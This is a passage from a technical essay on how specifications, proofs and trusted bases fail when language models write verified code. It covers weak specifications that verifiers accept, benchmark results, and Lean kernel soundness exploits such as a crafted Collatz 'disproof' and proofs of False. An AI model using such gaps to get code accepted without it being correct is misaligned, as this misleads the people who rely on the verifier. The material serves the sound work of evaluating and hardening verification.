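The proofs covered only the model, while the tests ran on the production code, including parts that the model left out, so these counts do not show that testing is five times as effective as proof. The differential tests also relied on the model for the right answers, so they found some of the 21 bugs because the developers had written a precise description of Cedar. Monad's provisional balance bug was likewise a mismatch between a proved model and its implementation. A differential test could have caught it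 only if it also reproduced the timing that made one node crash while the others kept running.

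## What happens when the language model also writes the specification?

Take the first version of `Largest`, which starts `m` at 0 and returns 0 for [-2, -1], and delete the postcondition `m in xs`. This specification remains:

```dafny
  requires |xs| > 0
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |xs| ==> xs[i] <= m
```

Dafny now accepts the buggy method with the same two invariants that looked natural at first. With suitable invariants, it would also accept a method that returns the sum of the elements' absolute values, because that sum is never smaller than any element. Both proofs are valid, but the specification is wrong, and if a model wrote it, perhaps nobody has read it.

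Comparing two sets makes it possible to describe such mistakes exactly. For an input *x*, let *R(x)* be the results that satisfy the request and *S(x)* the results that satisfy the specification. The specification is

- weak if, for some *x*, *S(x)* contains a result that is not in *R(x)*
- over-strict if, for some *x*, *R(x)* contains a result that is not in *S(x)*

For *x* = [-2, -1], *R(x)* contains only -1, while the shortened specification allows -1, 0, 1 and every larger integer, so it is weak. If the author had instead kept both postconditions but typed `xs[i] < m`, the result would have to be in the list and larger than everything in it, so *S(x)* would be empty. People tend to notice an over-strict specification because proofs of correct code keep failing. A weak one makes proofs easier and causes no error message.

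A precondition that excludes too many inputs also makes the specification weak, because any result for an excluded input satisfies the specification.

An unfaithful specification leaves out part of what the request asks for. If the user asks for the largest number and its position, a specification that covers only the number allows any position. Every unfaithful specification is weak, but this kind of weakness is harder to find than a gap in a postcondition. Testing the postcondition can expose the gap, but there is no postcondition to test for behaviour that the specification omits altogether.

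### The same misreading in code and specification

If a model misreads "largest" as "largest in absolute value", it can write that mistake into its specification as easily as into its tests. For [-5, 3], the specification then allows the wrong answer, -5, and excludes the right one, 3, so it is both too weak and too strict. The excess strictness goes unnoticed because the code follows the same misreading and the proof succeeds.

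Some requests can be read in more than one way, and a model may write a different specification for each reading. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) discusses a HumanEval task that asks for a function to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. The programmer wanted to drop every number that occurs more than once, so that [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] becomes [1, 3, 4]. The description could also mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4]. GPT-4 wrote a postcondition for each reading. For the programmer's reading, it required every number in the result to occur exactly once in the input. For the other, it required the result to have as many distinct values as the input.

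A programmer who sees both postconditions can tell at once that the request was ambiguous and choose the right one. Writing a specification has this benefit only if someone looks at the postconditions. If the pipeline picks one reading and goes straight to the proof, the ambiguity stays hidden.

### Weak specifications are easier to prove

A proof requirement can favour bad specifications even without any misreading. Xie and colleagues describe two attempts at a task from their VeriContest benchmark: find the first and last position of a number in a sorted array, or return [-1, -1] if it is absent. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a correct binary search, but its only postcondition was that the result has two elements. Verus accepted it. GPT-5.5 wrote a specification that related the positions to the number, but its proof failed because it did not use the array's sorted order at the point where it was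 needed. A pipeline that keeps only what verifies would keep the nearly empty specification and discard the useful one.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model writes 60 faithful specifications and 40 weak ones, and can prove its code against 15% of the faithful ones and 90% of the weak ones. The verifier then accepts 9 programs with faithful specifications and 36 with weak ones, so four out of five accepted programs have a weak specification. Freezing the specification stops the model from weakening it during the proof, but doesn't fix one that was weak from the start.

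Many bad specifications are not dangerous, because they do not compile. GPT-5.5 failed to write an adequate specification for 43% of the VeriContest problems, but 72% of those failures were syntax errors, which Verus rejects. So about 12% of its specifications were valid Verus but wrong. The same calculation gives about 37% for Claude Opus 4.7. Some of these specifications differed from the reference only in their precondition, which may be harmless.

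### Accepted programs with no postcondition

To measure how much an acceptance rate can miss, Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt the Dafny pipeline of Li and colleagues with Claude Opus 4.7 and had it write ten programs for each problem in three Python benchmarks. They then counted how many accepted programs had a postcondition, and how many had one that used a predicate or function from the separate specification file.

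| Benchmark | Programs written | Accepted by Dafny | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs with a postcondition that uses a named predicate or function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,640 | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,280 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 10,550 | 92.2% | 10.9% | 2.3% |

The cause is probably the prompt, which Vempaty and colleagues copied from the original paper. It contains an example of a method without a postcondition, followed by a main program with test cases in `expect` statements. Dafny assumes an `expect` statement is true during verification and checks it only when the program runs. Verifying such a program therefore shows little more than that it terminates and never reads outside an array. The buggy `Largest` would pass verification if it had no `ensures` lines.

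The test results confirm that Dafny's acceptance was weak evidence of correctness here. Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 HumanEval programs, but only 1,270 of the 1,640 passed the expanded tests by Liu and colleagues. At least 355 accepted programs, or 22%, therefore failed the tests.

The percentages in the last column understate how well the pipeline did because they leave out good postconditions that name no predicate, such as `ensures r == 2 * x` for a function that doubles a number. The 5.3% is the fairer figure for HumanEval, although it also counts trivial postconditions. The experiment does not show that Opus 4.7 could not write postconditions, since it was following an example that had none. Vempaty and colleagues did not test other models or prompts.

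Programs with a postcondition passed the tests less often than those without, by 14 percentage points on HumanEval and by 6.5 and 9.4 points on the other two benchmarks. The model may write postconditions more often for harder problems, so this gap doesn't show that writing them makes code worse. On HumanEval, only 86 programs had a postcondition.

### Proved programs that fail tests

VCG, the group's own pipeline, does require postconditions that refer to the specification file, and in its Rust version every component of a program must meet this rule and verify. Vempaty and colleagues then ran the fully verified programs on hidden tests:

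- On MBPP-Rust, a set of 208 short problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs failed (11.5%).
- On 687 LeetCode problems from VeriContest, 229 of 1,545 failed (14.8%).

The language model may write a specification that is too weak to rule out incorrect code. The paper illustrates this with a predicate called `MaxCorrect`, which is meant to define the maximum of a list but accepts any non-negative number. A method that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] therefore satisfies it.

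But a failed test does not prove that the specification was wrong. The mistake could also have been in how the components fit together, the translation from Dafny to Rust, the code connecting the program to the tests, or a test's expected result. A correct program could also have run out of time. Vempaty and colleagues list these possibilities but do not estimate how many failures each caused, so 11.5% and 14.8% are upper limits on the share that failed because of a bad specification.

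They may still understate how many specifications were bad, because correct code can come with a weak specification, as Opus 4.7's binary search did. Of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that were proved and also passed the tests, only 535 (41%) had a specification that matched the reference under VeriContest's own checks. Not all of the other 781 are cause for concern, because VeriContest requires the precondition to be equivalent to the reference. A precondition that admits more inputs fails this check, even though the proof then covers more inputs. If the postcondition failed, though, the user had working code and a proof that added little to the tests.

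### Specifications for changes to real projects

In a large project, a model also has to work out which functions a request affects. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a benchmark that adds a formal specification to each of the 500 issues in SWE-benchVerified. It tests Claude Opus 4.8 with three verification tools: Nagini (for Python), Velvet (built on Lean) and Lean itself.

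| What the model had | Nagini | Velvet | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the issue and the code | 85.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| A verifier, and instructions to write its own specification | 85.6% | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| A verifier and the benchmark's specification | 96.2% | 94.0% | 95.2% |

The percentages are the share of issues for which the model's patch passed the hidden tests. The first row is a single run because it involves no verifier. The model gained nothing from writing its own specification, but with a correct one it resolved about two thirds of the issues it would otherwise have failed. Part of that gain came from learning which functions needed to change. When Ma and colleagues gave the model only those locations, it resolved 88.2% of the issues, so the rest of the specification's content added about seven percentage points.

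To find out what was wrong with the model's own specifications, Ma and colleagues separately asked it to write a specification for each issue and an implementation that meets it. Three language models then audited each specification, partly by running trial implementations through the verifier. A specification passed if a majority of the three found no fault. The pass rate was 46.0% with Nagini, 60.0% with Velvet and 61.4% with Lean, an average of about 56%.

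The most common fault by far was leaving out behaviour that the issue required, which affected 42.5% of the specifications on average. Another 13.1% were so strict that the intended behaviour would violate them. Only 3.9% allowed a buggy version of a function they covered to pass verification. When Opus 4.8 specified a function, its specification usually excluded bugs, but it often left out other functions that the fix had to change.

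The quality of the specification went along with the quality of the patch. Ma and colleagues audited the specifications that the model had written while working on the issues, without showing the auditors the patches. The specification failed the audit for 92.3% of the unresolved issues and 50.5% of the resolved ones. If 15% of patches fail overall, the chance that a patch fails when its specification has passed the audit is

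$$\frac{0.15 \times 0.077}{0.15 \times 0.077 + 0.85 \times 0.495} \approx 0.027$$

or about 3%. When the specification fails the audit, the chance is about 24%. A good specification is therefore strong evidence for the patch, while a bad one is weak evidence against it, since three quarters of those patches resolve the issue anyway.

These figures do not show that a better specification would have produced a better patch, because a confusing issue makes both the specification and the patch harder to write. An issue counted as "resolved" if the patch passed tests that Ma and colleagues found to be incomplete. The auditors were also language models, so they could have overlooked the same missing behaviour as the model that wrote the specification.

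### How many known bugs a model's postconditions catch

A more direct measure is to collect real bugs and see how many a model's postconditions would have caught. Endres and colleagues did this with 525 past bugs from Java projects. For every function that a bug fix had changed, GPT-4 and StarChat, a smaller open model, each wrote ten postconditions based on the code comments, with or without the buggy code. The researchers inserted the postconditions as runtime checks and counted a bug as caught if a postcondition held in every test of the fixed version and failed in at least one test of the buggy version.

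All the attempts together caught 64 bugs (12.2%). The best single setup, GPT-4 given the buggy code, caught 47 (9%). One of the 64 was in a function that wraps text to a given width. The comments define `width` as the number of characters per line, so GPT-4 required every line to be no longer than that. The buggy version violated this requirement when it indented a line.

The experiment used models from 2023, so the 12.2% is not an estimate for current ones. It may also be low because comments in real code often omit the behaviour that turned out to be wrong. But the figure makes the models look better than they were, because it doesn't count false alarms. Even in the best setup, only 39% of the individual postconditions compiled and held on the fixed code.

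HumanEval's descriptions are more complete, which let Endres and colleagues study the trade-off between correct and useful postconditions. When they asked GPT-4 for a postcondition without further guidance, 63% were correct, and the correct ones rejected 85% of wrong programs on average. When they asked for a simple postcondition covering only one aspect of the function, 77% were correct, but the correct ones rejected only 52% on average. Nearly half of the simple postconditions they examined checked the result's type, such as whether it is an integer, and postconditions with such checks caught few bugs.

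GPT-3.5 wrote the wrong programs. Some were real attempts at the task that contained hallucinated bugs, and others contained errors the researchers had asked for. The hallucinated bugs were harder to catch. Simple postconditions rejected 40% of the programs that contained them, compared with 52% of all the wrong programs. A check that relies on planted errors may therefore make a specification look stronger than it is.

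### Running the postcondition

A postcondition is a yes-or-no question about an input and a result, so it can often be turned into a program and run. Xie and colleagues built Post2Exe, a tool that does this for Verus. A postcondition that rejects a correct result is over-strict, and one that accepts a wrong result is weak.

Testing the specification can work much better than testing the code. The buggy `Largest` fails only on lists of negative numbers, so most tests miss the bug. But the weakened specification accepts a wrong result for every list, such as 9 for the largest element of [3, 8, 5]. A tester will find this flaw on the first attempt by adding 1 to any correct result and checking whether the specification accepts it.

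Xie and colleagues deliberately produced wrong results in three ways. A model wrote flawed variants of a correct program, a tool changed single operators in it, and a script altered the correct results directly, for instance by adding 1 or reversing a list. This gave a median of 2,610 wrong results per problem. Post2Exe could translate 854 of the benchmark's 1,006 postconditions. Of those, 60 accepted a wrong result. One was the original specification for finding the first and last position in an array. It allowed [-9, -8] because it did not require each position to be -1 or at least 0.

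Testing a specification by running its postconditions depends on knowing the right results. For every problem, VeriContest has a solution that a programming site has already accepted, whereas someone asking for new code usually has only a few examples. If a model writes more examples, it may base them on the same misreading of the request as the specification. Functions that the specification leaves out also go unchecked, because they have no postconditions to run.

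Some postconditions cannot run, such as those that quantify over infinitely many values. Post2Exe failed to translate 5.3% of the postconditions for easy LeetCode problems and 18.0% of those for hard problems, where the specifications are more complicated.

### Old bugs and deliberate changes to the code

When the task is to fix a bug, the old code can be used to test the specification, since it is known to be wrong. Ma and colleagues accepted a specification into their benchmark only if the code from before the fix failed to verify against it. They also changed single operators in the correct implementation and required most of the resulting programs, called mutants, to fail.

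A mutant's failure to verify can be misleading, because the cause may be unrelated to the specification. Suppose the corrected `Largest` still has `m in xs` as a loop invariant but no longer has it as a postcondition, and a mutant changes `m := xs[0]` to `m := 0`. Dafny rejects the mutant because the invariant does not hold on entry to the loop. The specification does not catch the error, so the mutant verifies if the invariant is removed.

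A stricter check tries to find a proof that the mutant meets the specification. Ma and colleagues had models look for any wrong implementation that verifies, with whatever proof it needs. Aggarwal and colleagues used a simpler version of this idea when they tested translated specifications with trivial programs. Finding a wrong program that verifies proves that the specification is weak, but the specification may still be weak if the search finds none.

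Checking that a specification rejects the old version also tests it against only one wrong program. If a bug affects two functions and the specification covers only one of them, the old code correctly fails to verify, but the other function remains unconstrained. This was the most common fault Ma and colleagues found in the specifications by Opus 4.8, although those specifications nearly always excluded bugs in the functions they covered.

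### Comparing independent versions

If the request, the specification and the code all describe the same behaviour, each should be reconstructible from the others. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into six checks. Dafny verifies the code against the specification, and GPT-4 makes five reconstructions, such as writing new code from the specification alone. *Clover* then compares each reconstruction with the original, running both versions of the code on five inputs, using Dafny to try to prove that the two specifications are equivalent, and using GPT-4 to judge whether two descriptions mean the same thing.

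One of the 60 textbook programs in the experiment finds the largest element of an array and has the same two postconditions as `Largest`. For each program, the researchers also made four flawed versions that Dafny accepts, for example by weakening the specification. With up to ten attempts at each check, 52 of the 60 correct programs (87%) passed all six checks, and none of the 240 flawed versions did.

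The most useful check had GPT-4 write a new specification from the description and Dafny compare it with the original. This check rejected all 60 programs in which only the specification had become weaker. The reverse check, which translated the specification back into prose and compared that with the description, rejected only 13 (22%). Sun and colleagues explain that GPT-4 tended to accept two descriptions unless they contradicted each other. For example, "returns a number at least as large as every element" leaves out part of "returns the largest element" but does not contradict it.

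This matters for pipelines that show the user a prose summary instead of the specification, as the chatbot by Li and colleagues does. A user can easily spot an extra rule in the summary, but to catch a missing one, they have to notice that it isn't there. A user reading quickly may be no better at such comparisons than GPT-4 was in 2023, though current models probably are better.

Sun and colleagues also applied their checks to 33 Dafny programs that other researchers had translated from Python by hand. The checks rejected nine, six of which were faulty. Five of the six had preconditions that contradicted their descriptions and the other had a trivial postcondition, so people evidently make the same mistakes as models.

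Comparing versions helps less against a shared misreading, because the model that makes the reconstruction may misread the request in the same way. GPT-4 made 20 attempts at writing both code and specification for each of the 60 tasks, and the checks never accepted a wrong one. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the researchers had written each description to allow only one result for every input, which left little to misread. They excluded two of the hand-translated programs because their descriptions were not precise enough.

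Requiring equivalent specifications can also reject good ones, as it did on CLEVER. When two sensible specifications differ because the request is ambiguous, the pipeline should ask the user which is right instead of discarding either.

### What expert reviewers find

Someone has to compare the specification with what the user wanted. VeriContest shows how hard this is even for experts. At least two people reviewed each problem that a coding agent had prepared, spending an average of about seven minutes on it. They found 45 faulty specifications. Post2Exe then found the 60 weak postconditions mentioned above. A manual check of the 152 postconditions that it could not translate found another 13, and a review of the preconditions found 14. In total, Xie and colleagues had to correct 132 of 1,006 specifications (13%), and the first review had found only about a third of these.

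Having a second reviewer helped catch weak postconditions. The two reviewers initially disagreed about 21 of the 152 postconditions that Post2Exe could not translate. Ten of those 21 turned out to be incomplete, so one expert had been ready to accept a weak postcondition in each of those 10 cases.

The reviewers disagreed, for example, about a LeetCode task on making two sizes of burger from given numbers of tomato and cheese slices. The program must return how many of each size to make, or an empty list if no combination uses up all the slices. The original specification required that if the result has two entries, a solution exists. It did not require the converse, so a program could satisfy it by always returning an empty list. The correction added one character, changing `==>` ("implies") to `<==>` ("if and only if").

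Reading the specification is also not always much quicker than reading the code. The median VeriContest problem has 26 lines of specification and 33 lines of code. *The Specification Spectrum*, an undated essay, argues that for a large, messy application, a complete formal specification is often longer and harder to write than the application. The essay gives no measurements. VeriContest's specifications are somewhat shorter than the code, but they are for small, well-defined problems, while the essay's claim is about software with less clear requirements.

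The essay also shows how easy it is to leave something out of a specification. To show how a general property can replace individual test cases, it tests a sorting function on random lists and checks that each element of the result is no larger than the next. A function that always returns an empty list passes, because the test does not require the result to contain the original elements. That function would fail the essay's ordinary test, which expects [1, 3, 2] to become [1, 2, 3]. Checking a specification against a few such examples takes little effort, and it may be the only check available to a user who cannot read Dafny or Lean.

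## What can still be wrong in code whose proof was accepted?

Even if the specification is exactly right, a proof is only as good as its trusted base. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, spell out what theirs contains. They verified 16,700 lines of Rust for SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library of Windows, with AI agents writing most of the proofs. Besides the specification, they trust:

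- the Rust compiler and the computer that runs its output
- two tools that translate the Rust code into Lean
- Lean's kernel, plus two proof tactics that run compiled code
- assumed facts about Rust's standard library and about some processor instructions
- the programs that call the verified functions, which must respect the preconditions

Anything on this list can be wrong without causing an error message. For hallucinated bugs, the important distinction is between failures that an ordinary mistake can trigger and failures that someone has to seek out deliberately.

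### The code around the proof

Ten AI agents, working on their own, wrote and verified lean-zip, an implementation of the zlib compression format in Lean. Its main theorem states that for every byte string *d* and every compression level *l*,

$$|d| < 2^{30} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{decompress}(\text{compress}(d, l)) = d$$

so anything under a gigabyte survives compression and decompression unchanged. The author of a blog post, kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, then had a Claude agent attack the program. He first deleted all theorems and documentation, so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with tools that detect memory errors, and wrote 48 more files by hand, modelled on known zlib vulnerabilities. In 105.8 million runs it found four crashing inputs, which led to two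 bugs. Neither was in the proved part.

One typical hallucinated bug survived in lean-zip, a verified project, because no theorem covered the function that opens ZIP archives. A ZIP file records the size of its compressed contents, and lean-zip requested that much memory without comparing the number with the length of the file. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes therefore crashes the program. The ordinary `unzip` tool makes the comparison.

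The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every compiled Lean program. To store *n* bytes, the runtime requests 24 + *n*, but a 64-bit sum starts again from zero when it reaches 2⁶⁴. For the largest possible *n*,

$$24 + (2^{64} - 1) \equiv 23 \pmod{2^{64}}$$

so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and then reads the file into them, overwriting whatever lies behind. The bug affected every version of Lean up to April 2026. An honest file never claims a size near 2⁶⁴, so the overflow matters mainly if someone builds a file to exploit it. The crafted file also depends on the missing check in the archive code: if lean-zip had compared the stated size with the file's length, neither bug would have been reachable through a ZIP file.

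Finding no bugs in the proved part is weaker evidence for the proofs than it seems. Lean checks array accesses and manages memory itself, so even unproved Lean code seldom has memory faults. The tools Claude used look for crashes and memory errors, not the wrong output that the theorem rules out.

Better evidence comes from an older study, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three systems that keep copies of data on several servers. All three were written and verified by people, one in Dafny and two in Rocq. The team found 16 bugs. None was in the protocols the servers use to coordinate, although the search had specifically targeted them and mature unverified systems have many such bugs.

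Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. For example, Verdi, one of the Rocq systems, saved a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events. It erased the old snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. Nine of the eleven bugs could make a server crash or hang. IronFleet, the Dafny system, had the least unverified code and no shim bugs.

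Three research prototypes are a small sample, but the zlib result nine years later fits the same pattern. A model that writes a verified core usually writes the connecting code too, and makes mistakes there at its usual rate. Bugs in that connecting code are likely to be the most common of the failures in this section.

### Facts assumed about other code

A verifier cannot check code in the operating system or an unverified library, so someone has to state how that code behaves. Most of the shim bugs came from wrong assumptions about this behavior. Verdi's developers assumed that one call to the operating system would return a client's whole request, but the network can deliver a request in pieces, and the server crashed on the first piece. The developers of Chapar, the other Rocq system, assumed that the network would deliver every message exactly once, but they used a protocol that can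 drop or repeat messages. A repeated old update could then overwrite newer data.

One case involved a standard OCaml function; both Rocq systems run in OCaml. When a message was too large to send, the function reported an error but kept the beginning of the message in a buffer. It could then put that fragment in front of the next message, which made servers store data no client had sent. The function's documentation did not mention this behaviour.

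Pipelines don't let the model add its own assumptions, but they still need assumptions about existing libraries. For example, the file given to the model might state that Rust's `wrapping_abs`, which computes absolute values, never returns a negative number. This is true of every 32-bit integer except −2³¹, which has no positive counterpart in 32 bits, so the function returns it unchanged. A proof that relies on the false assumption will pass, but the program will fail on that input.

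Language models have begun to write such facts too. In the SymCrypt project, agents helped describe processor instructions in Lean from the manufacturers' manuals, and Ho and colleagues consider expert review of these descriptions essential. A plausible misreading of a manual would be a hallucinated bug inside the trusted base and could not be detected by any proof.

Sometimes a proof depends on assumptions about code that does not exist yet. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) presents CopilotVerifier, which checks generated C programs that monitor other systems. These programs call user-supplied "trigger functions". The proof relies on several implicit assumptions about those functions, and the user must make sure they hold.

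People and models often misremember what a library does, so accidental failures of this kind are quite likely. Testing exposes them well, provided the tests simulate an unreliable environment. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that repeats and reorders network packets, interrupts disk writes and makes system calls fail. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs in their study.

### The compiler

A Lean proof is about the program's definition, but the computer runs the compiled version. Irving (2025), in *Yet another UInt64 miscompilation*, reported a case where the two differed. His example converts 2⁶⁴ to a 64-bit integer, which gives 0, and subtracts 1, which wraps around to 18,446,744,073,709,551,615. Lean's kernel could prove that this is the value, but the compiled code returned 1.

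The bug was in a pre-release version, and a Lean developer had a fix within five hours. But ordinary arithmetic on a constant was enough to trigger it. Although the proof could not have revealed the bug, a single test of the compiled program could have, because the wrong value was far from the right one.

The compiler can also affect whether Lean accepts a theorem. The tactic `native_decide` proves a claim by compiling it and running the result, which is much faster than evaluating it in the kernel. Irving used it to prove that his number was 1, combined this with the kernel's proof that it was not, and so proved `False`, from which any statement follows. A pipeline that checks the axioms behind a theorem can reject proofs that use `native_decide`, but the SymCrypt team allows them.

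Low-level library code can cause the same kind of trouble. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fault in the function that extracts substrings. The security company used it to get Lean to mark a nonsensical proof of the theorem as correct. The kernel's own rules were not at fault. The proof was a deliberate exploit, and a model that gets a loop wrong by accident is very unlikely to produce anything like it.

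With C, even the choice of compiler settings matters. CopilotVerifier uses the compiler Clang to determine what a C program means. Different flags, another version of Clang or another compiler could in principle change that meaning, and users have to make sure it does not change. A verified compiler such as CompCert would remove the problem. According to kirancodes.me, researchers who tested CompCert with random programs in 2011 found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes.

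### The model of the machine

Verifying a compiler requires a formal description of the processor, which can also be wrong. In *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler*, Rinard (2026) had Claude Code write the Axon compiler and its proofs in Lean in 34 days. Axon translates a small Fortran-like language into ARM assembly code. About 31,000 of its 38,000 lines are theorems and proofs. They establish that whatever the assembly program does, the source program could have done too, and that the compiler produces output for every well-formed program. The second guarantee rules out a compiler that satisfies the first by rejecting every program.

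Rinard did not read the verified code, but he had Claude test it as it grew, because proofs took so long that the project was unverified most of the time. He describes three bugs that the tests exposed.

One bug was in the remainder operator. Axon computes 17 % 5 by dividing first, which gives 3, and then subtracting 3 × 5 from 17, which leaves 2. The generated code wrote the quotient into a register that still held one of the two operands. If the 3 replaces the 5, for instance, the result is 17 − 3 × 3 = 8. Another bug was in the code that checked whether an array index was in range. It left the result of the check in the wrong register, so the program branched on a meaningless value. Both bugs would have made a proof fail later, but testing found them before Claude tried to prove something false.

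The remaining bug was that Axon stored values in x18, a register that macOS reserves, so a program cannot rely on finding its value there again. Claude noticed the problem because a test program gave a different result from its reference version. A proof could easily have missed it because the formal model describes the processor, on which x18 works like any other register, while the restriction comes from macOS. Rinard then added an explicit check that keeps Axon from using x18 and two other reserved registers.

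Proof attempts in turn exposed bugs that the tests had missed. When a program copied one floating-point variable to another, the compiler generated no code for the copy if the first was in memory and the second in a register. Few test programs contain that combination, but the proof had to cover it.

Claude also wrote the model of the processor, about 500 lines that no proof checks. Rinard looked through it and found it plausible, but did not audit it rigorously. It has one known inaccuracy. ARM processors have an instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds or subtracts a third, rounding only once, at the end. Axon's model rounds after the multiplication as well. With two significant digits, 1.1 × 1.1 − 1.2 would come out as

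$$1.21 - 1.2 = 0.01 \ \text{(processor)} \qquad\qquad 1.2 - 1.2 = 0 \ \text{(model)}$$

The difference is tiny in 64-bit arithmetic, but a program that tests whether the result is exactly zero could take a different path from the one the proof describes.

The usual remedy is to test the model against something independent. *Heimdall* (2026) presents a tool that translates eBPF programs, which run inside the Linux kernel, into Rust and checks that the two versions are equivalent. Its developers ran each of 43 instructions on 200 random inputs in their formal model and a separate interpreter. The results matched for every instruction, and the tests also exposed a bug in the interpreter. This method would probably have caught Axon's rounding error, given suitable inputs and a real processor to compare with. It would not have caught the misuse of x18, because each instruction behaves correctly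 on its own.

Such errors are less likely in older, established models, which many projects have used and corrected. A model that an agent recently wrote for one project can contain any ordinary mistake, so it is still necessary to run the finished program on the real machine.

### The checker

A bug in the checker seems the most serious problem, since it could affect every proof. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`. Anyone could use such a proof to "prove" that the first version of `Largest` meets both its postconditions.

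*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes at length from a postmortem in which Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, explained the bug. A data type can refer to itself through another type, as when a tree's nodes contain lists of trees. To handle this, the kernel builds a helper type. If the other type had a parameter that none of its fields used, the kernel left that parameter out of the helper type and so never checked what the proof had put there. An expression that breaks Lean's rules could go undetected there. The mistake was in the kernel's code, while the logic it implements was sound.

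The developers pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report, and Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) delivered it the same day. (Lean FRO is the non-profit organisation that develops Lean.)

A second checker is meant to catch such bugs. Besides Carneiro's Lean4Lean, Lean FRO (2026) lists nanoda, written in Rust, and others. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the reasoning: a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in a version written in another language. The Collatz case supports this only in part:

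- Lean4Lean had the same bug, because its code for these data types is a translation of the original kernel's.
- nanoda did not have the bug, but a version only a week old accepted the false proof anyway. It had an unrelated bug, and the proof hid its faulty expression in a form that this second bug let through.

Anyone using the current version of nanoda would have been safe, since its developers had fixed their bug a week before the report about Lean. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. A second checker therefore helps most if its developers wrote it independently and the user keeps it up to date.

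A week earlier, Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists five definite soundness bugs, including these two, that could let the kernel accept a false theorem. Two of the five also got past comparator, the tool that Lean FRO recommends for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest, unless the user ran an external checker too. Even a small kernel evidently had faults that nobody noticed until people searched for them with strong models.

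For hallucinated bugs, however, the danger is very small. The Collatz proof needed a metaprogram, a program that constructs Lean code, to pass the kernel a definition that Lean's front end, which handles ordinary files, would have rejected. A model that has mistakenly started `m` at 0 has no reason to write such a metaprogram. The risk is greater if a pipeline repeatedly prompts a capable model for a proof that does not exist. Forbidding metaprograms in submitted files would prevent this exploit. Dafny and Verus have no small kernel that rechecks Z3's answers, so their results depend on more code being correct, and an accidental error in that code is somewhat more plausible.

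The scripts that run the checker can also have bugs. Two of the 16 bugs in the 2017 study made IronFleet's verification tool report incorrect programs as verified. One occurred when the installed libraries were incompatible, the other when the operating system sent the tool a signal while it was running. A repair loop that accepts a file whenever the verifier returns no errors has the same weakness, because a verifier that crashes at the start also returns no errors. The loop should accept a file only if the verifier explicitly reports success.

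### Speed, memory and timing

The user who asked for the "Fibfib" function wanted it to be efficient, but the agreed specification did not mention speed. A model could satisfy it with a method body of one line:

```dafny
{
  return fibfibFunc(n);
}
```

Dafny accepts this at once because the postcondition requires exactly this value. But for n = 50, the slow function makes about 11 trillion calls, while the loop needs 48 passes.

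Axon's proofs cover its optimisation checks, yet one check was so slow that the compiler hardly responded. Claude found that the code was searching through long lists and replaced them with a faster data structure. A similar change later made the slowest compilations five times as fast. Claude also suggested a better way of assigning variables to registers, which made the compiled programs up to 1.85 times as fast. The slow versions were all correct, and Rinard noticed the problem because he had to wait for them.

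Proved code can still run out of memory. Verdi crashed when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, because a recursive function that Rocq had generated from verified code called itself so many times that it exhausted the memory reserved for such calls. The proof was valid because Rocq's logic does not limit how deep recursion can go. Fonseca and colleagues found this bug hard to prevent, and it is one of the three that their toolkit does not detect.

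Slow or memory-hungry code is a likely accident, but a test with large inputs usually reveals it.

Timing is harder to test. Suppose a function compares a password with the correct one and stops at the first character that differs. It always returns the right answer, but it takes slightly longer the more leading characters match, so an attacker who measures the time can guess the password one character at a time. This is the natural way to write a comparison, so a model could easily write it this way by accident. This only matters in code that handles secrets.

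SymCrypt's code is meant to take the same time whatever the secret is, but Ho and colleagues prove only that its results are correct. To check for leaks, SymCrypt's developers rely on fuzzing and symbolic execution of the compiled program. These methods can find known kinds of leak but cannot rule out all leaks.

A specification can include timing. *Granite* (2026) presents a method for proving that a processor design leaks no more information than a written contract allows. The contract, about 700 lines long, covers both what each instruction computes and what an observer could learn when it runs. The proofs remove the processor's design from the trusted base, which still includes the contract, the models of the memory system and the outside world, Rocq's kernel, and the program that prints the finished circuit in a hardware language.

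## When is it worth requiring a proof?

Suppose the checker is sound and the rest of the trusted base holds. What a proof requirement achieves then depends on four numbers:

- *p*, the share of test-passing code that is wrong
- *s*, the chance that such wrong code nevertheless satisfies the specification
- *w*, the chance that wrong code of this kind gets a proof
- *c*, the chance that correct code gets a proof

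Wrong code that violates the specification has no proof, so the checker never accepts it. The share of accepted code that is wrong is therefore

$$\frac{psw}{psw + (1-p)c}$$

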